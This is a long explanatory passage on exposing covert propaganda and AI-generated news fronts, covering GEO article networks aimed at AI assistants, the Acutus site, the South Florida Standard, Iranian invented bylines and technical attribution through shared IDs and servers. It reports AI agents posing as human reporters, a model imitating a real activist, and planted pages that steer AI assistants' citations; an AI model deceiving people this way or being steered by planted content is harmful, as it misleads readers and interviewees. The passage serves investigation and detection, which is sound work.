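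The timing of the articles is stronger evidence that somebody was coordinating them. On Bilibili, after one account posted about a small client, another typically followed about 24 hours later, compared with 90 hours if the posts had been at random times. This result could be circular, because posting on the same day was one of the signs used to pick out the accounts. The researchers therefore excluded accounts that had qualified only by posting together and repeated a related test of whether accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks. For 101 of 174 small clients, the overlap was still greater than chance would explain.

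Another check used a different language model to propose the client names. It proposed only 47% of the names the researchers had searched for, but those names led to 92% of the same accounts. This is probably because an account usually serves many clients, so an investigator who misses one name can reach the account through another. One account had promoted 44 clients. The CIA's foundations had the same weakness in the 1960s, when each conduit served several organisations.

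### What the assistants cited

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, nine questions that the network's articles were written to answer, such as which road-bike brand is best. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

The network's accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. Adding apparent copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%. Adding every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, but that figure includes some genuine coverage. All three figures apply to questions the network had targeted, so the share across AI answers in general is presumably much lower.

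Few people follow these accounts (the median account on Bilibili had nine followers), but that matters little if the intended reader is an AI assistant.

### Why the name stayed

In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that had made major AI assistants recommend a fictitious product. The programme used ranked lists as its example. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with ranking titles fell from half in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, and more titles were phrased as a buyer's question.

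A campaign for one bicycle brand kept publishing rankings for several months after the broadcast, then largely dropped them within days. In September 2026, 71 of its 80 articles used other formats. Many were presented as corrections, which warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

A detector that looked for ranked lists would have missed most of these articles, but a search for the brand would have found them. The client was paying for people to hear about its brand, so an article that didn't mention it would have been of little use. Consistent with this, the assistants named the client in 59% of cases when at least one cited page named it, and in 15% when none did. This is only an association, and some of the clients are known for other reasons.

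However, the study cannot show how often the names persist, because Tang and colleagues found accounts by searching titles for client names and would have missed any campaign that avoided them. The claim that the client's name has to appear rests mainly on what the client is paying for. It is convincing for a bicycle brand and should also hold for a little-known congressional candidate such as McCann.

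It is less convincing for other political clients. Forum promoted a view of the world, so it had no product to name. The false stories about Zelensky's property name the campaign's target, but a search for his name would return much of the world's press.

Even a rare name identifies only who benefits. A company may hire a marketing agency without knowing how the agency will distribute the articles, and a supporter can promote a candidate without telling the candidate. The names on the 37 American sites gave reporters candidates to question but did not lead them to the operator.

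### Sincere partisans

Lasswell's group had to read and classify everything by hand. Tang and colleagues used software to sort more than 730,000 articles, mostly by their titles. A language model could presumably also mark whole articles as plus, minus or zero, or compare a site's themes with those of a government broadcaster every day. Its judgements would need checking. Tang and colleagues' classifier put the probability that its label was right below 60% for a third of the placements it labelled.

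Analysts can test thousands of sites now that reading sites costs less, but they still face the problem that the Auhagen study left open. People who sincerely agree with an operator publish the same opinions as its fronts. As with AI-written text, a message is stronger evidence that an outlet is a front when fewer other outlets carry it. An opinion that one outlet in ten publishes raises the odds by a factor of ten at most, while promotion of an obscure brand, if found at only one outlet in 10,000, can raise them by a factor of 10,000. Hidden fronts are rare, so a factor of ten will usually leave the analyst with a long list of honest partisans.

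Changes of position can be more revealing than the positions themselves. The American Communist Party campaigned for resistance to fascism until Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939, then opposed American involvement in the war. It reversed itself again when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Anti-fascism alone cannot explain both reversals. The party did not hide its loyalty to Moscow, but the same pattern in a supposedly independent magazine would be good evidence that it was following someone else's line. It would not prove that the magazine was paid, since many party members followed the line out of conviction.

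The bicycle campaign changed in a similar way on a smaller scale. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new kinds of article in September, 16 had posted rankings of the brand in August. Independent cycling enthusiasts would be unlikely to all stop posting rankings within the same few days. But an analyst may wait years for a political client to change its mind, and some clients never do.

Full automation makes harmless articles almost free. Forum had to pay someone to write about tea, but an AI-run publisher can surround each political article with hundreds of neutral ones, so anyone who samples a few pages may see nothing unusual. Software that scans every page can still find the political articles, and the operator has to publish them because the neutral ones don't persuade anyone.

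## Contacting the reporters and checking that they exist

An outsider can check whether an article's author exists without judging the article's politics. Reporters who suspect a publication can call the newsroom and ask for the author, ask to meet the editor, look for the author's earlier work and visit the address on the contact page. A working journalist passes these checks without effort, because former employers, colleagues and interviewees know them.

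*Encounter* would also have passed this check. Anyone who called could have spoken to Stephen Spender, a well-known poet who had been publishing for decades. John Allan of the *Canberra Times* dealt directly with Forum World Features without discovering that the CIA was behind it. Both fronts had real staff, some of whom did not know of the CIA's role. Contacting reporters can show that a newsroom doesn't exist, but it is less likely to reveal who secretly runs a real one. The check is therefore more useful against an automated publisher, which may have no newsroom.

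### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen from the news site The Wire by Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written question-and-answer.

Calvin sent a screenshot of the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the email came from a generic address and that the detector Pangram rated it fully AI-generated. Searches found no Michael Chen publicly associated with Acutus, but the name is common, so this could not rule out a real reporter.

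There was nobody else to call because the site had no bylines, masthead or named editor, although it described its work as "independent reporting". It had launched on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 full-length articles. Pangram rated 69% of them as wholly machine-written, another 28% as partly so, and only three articles as human-written.

The best evidence came from code that Acutus, like AutoBait, sent to every visitor's browser, though its operators presumably hadn't meant anyone to read it. Acutus's code was for the editors' dashboard. A form for new articles had a field for background that the AI would use in writing the story, and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" might ask. Other parts of the code mentioned a "reporter agent" and included a message that interviews submitted by "the agent" would appear in the dashboard for review.

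Johnston concluded that Chen was this agent. That is very likely, though the code shows only that Acutus had such software, not that the software sent this email.

A public URL on the site also returned the internal record of how each article was made. An AI reviewer flagged problems and proposed corrections, and someone apparently accepted or rejected them. The median time from the first decision to the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed 10 seconds later. The AI reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published all 42 anyway. These records are better evidence than the detector's scores because they show how little time anyone spent on the articles.

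At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, believed the interviews were genuine. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who runs a video production firm, said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus then asked each of his clients whether it intended to keep working with him, and named the clients in an article.

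To look like a news service, Acutus needed living experts, and each one it contacted could check who was asking, but this did not guarantee quick detection. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the campaign group received an email from Chen in February, two months before Calvin did, and credits Johnston's investigation with revealing what Chen was.

### The alleged chain to a super PAC

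Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and retweeted another. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and Acutus published a surprising amount about New Hampshire and Maine.

Its articles also suited Novus's clients. In January Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage drug coverage for insurers. The published article quoted nobody from PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, but its internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". Novus lists PhRMA as a client. Another article quoted Hynes praising a governor's housing policy in terms that suited a home builders' association, which Novus also lists as a client.

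The client list also includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, it started in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI and support pro-AI candidates. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they tended to make the same arguments.

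| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | Website code, article records, detector | Shown |
| "Michael Chen" was software | The email, no trace of the man, code for an AI interviewer | Very likely |
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts and quotation, overlap with clients | Plausible, circumstantial |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's client list | Shown, by Novus's own account |
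| Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future | His public role | Shown |
| Leading the Future paid for articles on Acutus | Similar arguments, and the links above | Inferred, with no record of a payment |

The links between Novus, Targeted Victory and the super PAC would exist even if the PAC had never heard of Acutus. Novus has other clients, most of the articles were not about AI, and Hynes routinely shared messages in line with the PAC's position, so he may have published these articles because he agreed with them. According to Johnston's headline, the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, but in the text he writes more cautiously that it "may be using" it. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". OpenAI had not answered his questions about them when he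 published.

Johnston also had a stake in the story, since he believed that the same political operation was attacking him through an anonymous account. Anyone could check his evidence about the website by opening the same code while it was online, but his account of who paid for the site rests much more on his own judgement.

On 1 June, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it does not direct the super PAC Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had supported the PAC in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that a spokesman for the PAC denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

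But Nathan Leamer, who runs the PAC's advocacy arm, Build American AI, had described the arrangement differently. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Calling the PAC OpenAI's, as Johnston's headline does, is therefore an interpretation. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. None of these replies settles whether the PAC, or Targeted Victory on its behalf, paid Novus for articles. In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had been behind several anonymous accounts on X, which The Midas Project had helped expose. This makes a similar arrangement with Acutus more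 believable, but it is not evidence of one.

### The South Florida Standard

Acutus did not name its reporters on its site, but the South Florida Standard listed a full newsroom staff, with portraits. Its editor-in-chief was Sofia Delgado, a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* adds that she supposedly had more than 15 years' experience covering local politics. Her staff included Blake Morrison, an investigative reporter, and DJ Lattimore, a sports reporter. They published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday.

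WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) gives the full account of how the Florida Trib, a real local news outlet, investigated the site with the podcast *Question Everything*. Most of the reporters had no professional history outside the site, and their few social media profiles dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers. Someone who had really covered politics for 15 years would have left hundreds of articles elsewhere. AI had generated the staff and rewritten stories from real outlets, many apparently from a site called Florida Politics.

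When The Florida Trib began asking questions, the administrators removed the staff biographies and then took the site offline, though the Internet Archive still has copies. Before that, they had answered by email without giving their names. They said that AI had generated the reporters' names at random, that the site had no corporate owner, and that they planned to sell it to an investor.

Some of the names followed a pattern. At least nine reporters on the Standard and two sister sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. One of them, who covered the car industry, had the same name as a man who had sold Ferraris that did not exist. At times in 2023, every reporter on the homepage of one sister site, the San Francisco Download, had the name of a convicted fraudster.

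One of those names was Drew Chapin. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor, examined the sites' code and found links to The Discoverability Company, which Chapin had founded. Chapin had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021 and now helps other people improve the search results for their names. In an online seminar, his advice was to "bury it" by publishing new material that pushes the old results down the page.

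A fake reporter with a client's name would serve that purpose, since every article under the byline is another page for a search engine to find. Chapin would not confirm or deny that any of the people were clients, but he admitted responsibility for the site. He called it a six-month experiment to learn how search engines treat his clients' unwanted results. The archived pages from 2023 show that the site had been running for longer than that.

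Contacting the site and its owner achieved more here than it did with Acutus. The code led reporters to Chapin, who admitted responsibility when they asked him. Without his answer, The Florida Trib would have had a strong technical connection to a company but would not have known for certain who there was responsible.

Chapin said he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors in all. That is about 13 visitors per page, and he agreed that the experiment had not worked very well. He showed a reporter how an AI assistant could produce a new local news site, complete with staff, in 15 minutes on a $10 domain, whereas it took two news organisations and a professor to expose one of his sites.

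### Seven writers in real outlets

An Iranian operation that OpenAI called Bogus Bylines invented writers whose work ran in real publications, so they were not fronts in the sense used here. It used seven names, including Ervin B. Hoskins and Michael Harrison. Mina (2026) describes them in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* as supposed freelance writers and commentators, mostly American. An editor who received an article from one of them faced the same question as Calvin.

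The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked whether it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the model's suggested changes and had it write a covering email to the editor. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. It rated the operation four on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

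Reports differ on how many outlets published the articles, but about a dozen is the safer figure. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, gives roughly a dozen, Mina more than a dozen and Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* exactly 12. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian version of a *Washington Post* story, gives at least 20. The translation is rough, and seems to have turned a warning about the war's eventual bill into one about draft legislation. The 20 may be another error, or it may include sites that reprinted articles.

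Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles, over a fifth of the total, under four or more of the names. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* found others in International Policy Digest, Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

#### What the editors checked

The best-documented case is a column by Hoskins in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. It came through PeaceVoice, a small organisation in Oregon that had supplied the paper with columns for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, normally avoided PeaceVoice's articles because his readers are very conservative, but he found this one thoughtful, and it did not attack Donald Trump. He did not verify who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had been unaware of the deception.

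The Daily Kos articles appeared in a section where members post without prior staff review, so no editor checked the author first. Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor have both removed the articles and are reviewing their procedures. It is not clear how Middle East Monitor had vetted the writers.

Looking up Hoskins's earlier work might well have reassured an editor. Hoskins had an author page on Middle East Monitor, an established site (*Ervin Hoskins*, 2026), and accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Each article an outlet accepted became a genuine credential for the next submission. The South Florida Standard's reporters had no such credentials, since all their work was on sites that Chapin controlled.

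Other checks would have raised doubts. OpenAI's public verification tool identified Hoskins's photograph in the *Star* as one made with OpenAI's software. Information on his social media accounts pointed to activity in Iran, although his profile called him American. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Each check takes a few minutes, but an editor has to be suspicious first, and a thoughtful column about the cost of a war gives little reason for suspicion.

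Invented journalists are older than language models. OpenAI compared the seven writers with Alice Donovan, a fake journalist used in a Russian campaign in 2017. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles published under the name Margaux Blanchard that AI had probably written, and it remained unclear who was behind them. In the Iranian case, by contrast, the operators had used OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could see their prompts. These were in Persian, which pointed to the operators' origin. OpenAI could not identify the operators, but thought they were probably a commercial firm working for a client.

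### Borrowed names

Using a real person's name is riskier for a covert operation than inventing a writer, because the real person can object and has good reason to expose the operation. When Doppelganger put a *Washington Post* journalist's name on a false article, both the journalist and the paper could deny it at once, and the paper also had trademarks to defend. The International Burke Institute took the same risk when it listed scholars without their consent.

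Operators seem increasingly willing to take the risk. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russia's impersonation of Western media brands rose by 850% in a year, to nine and a half times as many cases, though a growth rate alone does not show how common the practice is. This may be because a false story with a famous logo needs only a day or two to spread. A denial exposes the clone, but the story may already have spread by then, and the denial does not identify who made the clone. A front that wants to build a reputation over several years would lose much more by being exposed.

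The owner of a name must also find out that it is being used before they can object. Mina describes an Anthropic investigation of an operator who gave the model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to an imitation. The activist could have objected to a published article, but he could not see those conversations. If the names on Chapin's sites did belong to his clients, they would not have wanted to object.

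### Which checks still work

An emailed reply is now almost no evidence that a reporter exists. "Michael Chen" could write to experts and handle their answers, and a professor was satisfied with the exchange. Phone and video calls still take more effort to fake, but software can converse in a natural voice and animate a face, so a successful call is weaker evidence each year. A refusal to speak is still a useful warning, as it was for Calvin, although some real reporters also prefer to write.

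Written credentials have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used automated scripts to write résumés for fraudulent job applications, with consistent work histories, education and references. An editor learns little from documents the applicant supplied. Records that other people made long before the application, such as a printed newspaper from 2012, are much harder to fake, and so is a former editor whom the caller has found independently. The earliest article OpenAI found under any of the seven names was from July 2025, so an editor who asked Hoskins for work from ten years earlier would probably have received nothing verifiable. But many honest writers are new too, and the seven were building a real publication history month by month.

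Meeting someone at the office is stronger evidence, since a language model can't be there in person, but the meeting shows only that a person works there. The other operation in OpenAI's October report was the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America that Russians apparently controlled through an invented identity. It recruited local people, who did genuine research and, according to OpenAI, had no idea whom they were working for. A visitor who met them could have come away convinced that the organisation was legitimate. However, they could have provided useful evidence if the visitor had asked who hired them and whether they had ever met that person.

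Visits are also too slow for the number of sites that now exist, which Manach's count puts in the thousands in France. Reporters will have to save visits for sites that already look suspicious on other evidence. Even if a site's reporters turn out not to exist, it may be a content farm with made-up bylines and no political operator.

Checking who is legally responsible for a publication is the method that automation affects least. Software can write under any name, but it cannot own a company, sign a contract or pay damages for libel, so only a person or a registered company can accept liability for a publication. The South Florida Standard claimed to have no corporate owner, and Acutus did not explain who ran it. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told The Florida Trib that the only remedy was to find somebody who "actually controls the keys". A court can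 make the named owner answer questions, even if that person is a figurehead, as John Hay Whitney was for Forum World Features.

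## Technical links between websites

Even when a website names no owner, someone registered its domain, rented a server and probably signed up for a service that counts visitors or places advertisements. An operator with many sites tends to reuse the same accounts because it is less work, and outsiders can look up many of the matches. Casey Frechette used such matches to trace the South Florida Standard to Drew Chapin's company, and Jean-Marc Manach uses them to group French AI sites by owner.

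### What sites under one operator share

An analytics tag is a short piece of code that sends a record of each page visit to a service such as Google Analytics. It contains an account ID, which the service uses to add the visit to the right customer's statistics. Advertising tags work the same way, except that the ID also determines who gets paid. Anyone can read these IDs in a page's source code, and search tools list the other sites that carry them. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) describes an automated method that collected Google IDs from page code, network traffic and cookies, then grouped the sites that shared one. It found at least one ID on 385 fake-news sites and 1,025 real-news sites.

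Every domain points to a server's numerical address, or IP address. Some companies keep records, known as passive DNS data, of which domains have pointed to which addresses over the years. A certificate lets a browser open an encrypted connection to a site, and one certificate can cover several domains. The registration record, or WHOIS record, gives the date someone registered the domain and sometimes a name. Sites can also share page templates, image names and the comments programmers leave in code.

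Many technical matches between websites are not evidence of a shared owner. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), the Tow Center looked up one site hosted by Squarespace and another hosted by Wix, and found more than five million domains at each IP address. Someone can also plant a match to mislead investigators. In May 2026 someone cloned the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* and entered the name of Leonid Nevzlin, a real shareholder in the paper, in the clone's registration record. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, uses the case to explain how it rates clues by whether they are authentic, whether they are unique to one owner and whether someone could have planted them. Nevzlin's name was in the record, but registrars do not check such names, so it was only a lead.

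*About the Indicator Tier System and Interpreting Results*, the guide to the free comparison tool Information Laundromat, sorts matches into three tiers. It puts server addresses and registration details in the top tier but warns that shared hosting can produce false matches. Indicator gives a widely shared address its lowest rating. The ranking below combines both rating systems and follows Indicator's on server addresses.

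| What two sites share | Evidence of common control | How unrelated sites could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising account | Strong | An agency uses one account for several clients, or someone copies the ID |
| Analytics or tag-management ID | Strong | The same |
| A certificate that names both domains | Strong in most cases | Some hosting and protection services put unrelated customers on one certificate |
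| Unusual code, version labels, developers' comments | Fairly strong | A contractor reuses its software for another customer |
| Registrant's name or email address | Moderate | Anyone can enter someone else's |
| Server address | Moderate if few sites use it, otherwise very weak | Hosting companies put many customers on one server |
| Registration date | Weak for a pair, stronger for a large batch | People register thousands of domains every day |
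| Popular theme, publishing software or host | Very weak | Millions of sites use them |

Several matches may be only one piece of evidence. If 15 sites share the same server address, mail server and name server, all three matches probably result from one choice of hosting company. Indicator recommends grouping clues by the decision that produced them and counting each decision once.

### From one Michigan site to 1,200

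In October 2019 the *Lansing State Journal* reported that about three dozen local news sites owned by Metric Media had appeared in Michigan. Priyanjana Bengani of the Tow Center started with one of them and noticed that many of its stories came from the Michigan Business Daily, which had a sister site in every other state. The Rhode Island site carried an ID from New Relic, a service that monitors website performance. A search for that ID produced 138 sites. One of them led to registration records in the name of Brian Timpone, the founder of Journatic.

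Bengani then looked up which other domains shared a server address with the 138 sites, checked those domains for tracking IDs, and repeated the process with any new domains. She also checked the matches by hand to remove false ones. She found at least 450 sites in 21 networks under five organisations, and 189 of the sites belonged to Metric Media.

No single kind of match would have found all the sites. The largest network, with almost 130 sites, shared no server address with the others, and most Metric Media sites lacked the New Relic ID. But an ID from the audience-measurement service Quantcast connected Metric Media to two of the other groups.

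Columbia Journalism Review's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020) reports that more than 1,200 sites had been found with the same techniques by August 2020. More than 960 belonged to Metric Media. One automatically generated story had appeared on over 850 domains, with different stock photographs.

Ownership was harder to work out. Facebook listed Metric Media as the owner of one business site, a company called Franklin Archer as the owner of its sister site, and no owner for a third. The two companies gave different addresses but the same phone number. The technical links showed that the organisations shared resources, but the Tow Center needed tax and campaign-finance records to find out who was paying them.

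### Paperwall

*PAPERWALL* (2024), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, is a good example of how to treat weak evidence such as shared server addresses. The Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* had found six sites with names like Roma Journal that posed as Italian news outlets but were missing from the national register, where Italian law requires outlets to appear. Citizen Lab found that all six had pointed to at least one of three server addresses. Each address could have hosted thousands of domains, but fewer than 100 had used the three, so the addresses probably had only one customer.

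Citizen Lab found 74 domains that had used the three addresses. It marked four as doubtful because they had used the addresses only before or after the rest of the network did. It then repeated the search starting from 18 Korean-language sites that a South Korean government agency had exposed, which brought the total to 123 domains. Almost all hosted sites that posed as local outlets in 30 countries. The sites also shared a few usernames. Posts under the username "Tina" appeared on 44 of them, in Europe, Asia and Latin America.

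The South Korean agency had attributed its 18 sites to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen, mainly because Haimai sold space on them. Citizen Lab considered this insufficient because it found at least three other companies selling space on the network. It also gave little weight to the sites' hosting at the Chinese company Tencent, because anyone with a phone number and a bank card can rent a server there.

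Citizen Lab was convinced by an ID from AdSense, Google's service for paying publishers. The ID appeared on the network's two earliest domains and also on Haimai's official website and a related site. A stranger could have copied it, but any advertising income would then have gone to Haimai, so the only obvious motive would be to frame the firm.

The ID identified the contractor but could not show who, if anyone, had ordered the articles attacking Beijing's critics, which appeared among far more numerous commercial press releases. Citizen Lab also did not attribute Times Newswire, a service that supplied much of the network's content, to Haimai. Times Newswire used the same hosting company and page-building software as Paperwall, but so do many unrelated sites.

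### The numbered family

Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, traced a set of Pentagon-linked sites through several independent connections. She started with the Arabic-language Al-Fassel and the Farsi-language Pishtaz News, which The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) had identified. Both sites stated on their About pages that they were "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", but they did not say which part of the government, and they made no disclosure on Instagram. They were therefore less covert than Paperwall, but a reader who saw only their Instagram posts would not have known who was behind them.

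The Intercept connected them to an older military programme, the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, which US Special Operations Command began in 2008 to run foreign-language news sites. The contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), had a contract worth $10 million in the first year, according to Lawfare. Congress ended the funding in 2014, but many of the sites reappeared under new names as publications of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East.

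Al-Fassel and Pishtaz used the same disclosure sentence, word for word, as the surviving sites from that programme. Their web addresses also had the same structure as those of one surviving site, and they used the same picture on error pages and the same poll asking whether readers liked the article. Al-Fassel's posts on X often carried a location tag for Lutz, Florida, close to CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa.

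These similarities suggested a shared contractor but did not identify one. Sam Biddle of The Intercept had contacted DiResta for comment because she had co-written *Unheard Voice*, a 2022 report on Pentagon-linked accounts. She began examining the sites' code, and *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes what she found.

The sites' web addresses contained the letters "gc" and a number, and their code contained version labels such as gc1_2.7.0. Al-Fassel was number 1 and Pishtaz number 3. DiResta found five more sites with the same kind of label.

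| Code | Site | Languages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| gc_1 | Al-Fassel | Arabic | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gaza |
| gc_3 | Pishtaz News | Farsi | Iran's military, economy and repression |
| gc_4 | Entorno Diario | Mainly Spanish and English | China's role in Latin America |
| gc_6 | Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| gc_7 | GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
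| gc_8 | BlueShift News | English | Space |
| gc_9 | Focus News | Several | The Indo-Pacific and China |

The numbering also suggests that sites 2 and 5 exist or once existed, but DiResta has not identified them. Investigators have used distinctive strings in code before. *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified 41 pro-Russian sites with the string "ZOV" in their source code.

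Shared labels show that sites run on the same software, but a contractor can sell its software to several customers. DiResta's second link was a Google Tag Manager container, a bundle of tracking tags managed from one account. Any page that includes the container's ID loads the tags that the account's owner has put in it. The same container was on Pishtaz, Kontur, BlueShift, Focus and Al-Mashareq, an older site that openly named CENTCOM as its sponsor.

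The third link came from Google's public ad archive, which identifies the advertiser. GDIT, a verified advertiser, was running ads for all seven sites and for CENTCOM Citadel, a publication openly sponsored by the Pentagon. Three of the seven sites did not carry the container, but the ads still linked them to GDIT.

The code, the tag account and the advertisements count as separate pieces of evidence under Indicator's test, because somebody had to create or buy each one. Together they make it very likely that GDIT worked on all seven sites.

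DiResta cautions that the advertisements alone do not prove that anyone in the military assigned the work, had editorial control or commanded it. She does not know which contract paid for the sites or who approved them. GDIT could have handled only the promotion while another company ran the newsrooms, although the older contract makes a larger role plausible. Neither CENTCOM nor the Department of Defense replied to The Intercept.

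The advertising also helps explain the sites' reach. Their main X accounts had few followers but drew more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario's Spanish account had over 56 million views on 227 posts, or about 247,000 per post. Its English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. X has no comprehensive archive of advertisements, so DiResta inferred that someone had paid to promote the Spanish posts. She found no bot network or group of influencers large enough to explain the views.

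### What Entorno Diario published

Entorno Diario went offline after a little over two years. DiResta used the Internet Archive to recover the text of 553 pages published between July 2023 and September 2025. About 70% mentioned China or a Chinese organisation, and no article seemed to present Chinese activity in Latin America favourably.

She then checked 42 articles that the site had promoted on X, by hand and with two language models. Most of the events had happened, and other sources usually confirmed the statistics and quotations. Only one article had a major factual error, which was confusing Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. The 42 articles were the ones the operator most wanted people to see, not a random sample.

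The propaganda was mainly in the choice of subjects and the way the articles combined facts. One article connected a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company that was more than two years late in building a hospital, on the grounds that the victim had to go to one further away. Both facts were true, but they did not show that the delay had anything to do with her death.

A fact-checker would have found little wrong with such a site, and its reporters would also have been hard to judge. The seven sites used 55 bylines, and DiResta could not verify 31 of them. One was the Chinese name of Garfield the cat, and another, Aurora Lane, is a journalist in the film *Passengers*. She does not conclude that the 31 people were invented, because some may have had no public profile or used a pseudonym for safety. Other bylines belonged to real journalists, and roughly a third of the recovered articles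 came from the news agency AFP. Six names appeared on more than one site, which suggests that the sites shared an editorial operation.

### How size increases the chance of a mistake

The AdSense ID in Paperwall was on two of 123 domains. A larger network gives its operator more opportunities to make such a mistake. The chance that at least one site contains a revealing error follows the formula Grimes used for insiders, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of sites and p is the chance of an error on each. If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% for 10 sites and 71% for 123.

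| Sites | Chance of at least one revealing error | Average number of sites with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,200 | Over 99.99% | 12 |

The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real rate from exposed networks, because investigators tend to find the ones that made mistakes. The result also depends on p staying the same as the network grows. If an operator's software makes revealing errors on only one site in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error across 300 sites falls to 26%.

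The formula also treats each site's errors as independent. In the extreme case where software copies one template 300 times, either all the sites have an error or none do, so the chance of an error is 1%, the same as for one site. With ten separate templates, each used for 30 sites, the chance is about 10%.

An error exposes a site only if somebody looks at that site and recognises the error. An investigator who has found only ten of the 300 sites has about a 10% chance of seeing an error. The 95% figure is also only the chance of exposing at least one site. On average, three of the 300 sites contain an error, so if nothing connects the sites, the other 297 may stay hidden.

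Two of these assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Sites built from one template are easy to connect, but they don't provide 300 separate chances of a mistake. Sites with nothing in common do, but a mistake on one exposes only that site. The 95% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance of exposing a whole network only when its sites share enough to be connected but someone still sets each one up separately. Paperwall seems to have been such a case, since server addresses and usernames connected its sites, and two of the sites carried the ID that identified the firm.

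### Does automation break the links?

An operator who mass-produces sites has a reason to share templates between them, since automation is meant to avoid repeating the same work. AutoBait left its prompts in the code of its sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports at least 200 new sites from the Russian network CopyCop but only marginal improvements in its methods.

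Software can also vary the articles it produces. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* describes a French government investigation of 13 sites. The investigation built on Fulde-Hardy's findings about Falsos Amigos, the network that used AI to rewrite CGTN's articles. The sites differed in tone and style, but their posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, and the French agency concluded that CGTN managed them. The timing depended on how the operator distributed the articles, so rewriting the text did not change it.

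The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (June 2026) described La Tilde, a Spanish and English site that mixes personal finance tips with praise for American military operations. The site has no bylines, and Pangram rated some articles as partly or wholly AI-written. Its About page had the same disclosure sentence as Al-Fassel and Pishtaz, and the names of its subdomains (separate sections of its web address) revealed plans for editions in seven countries.

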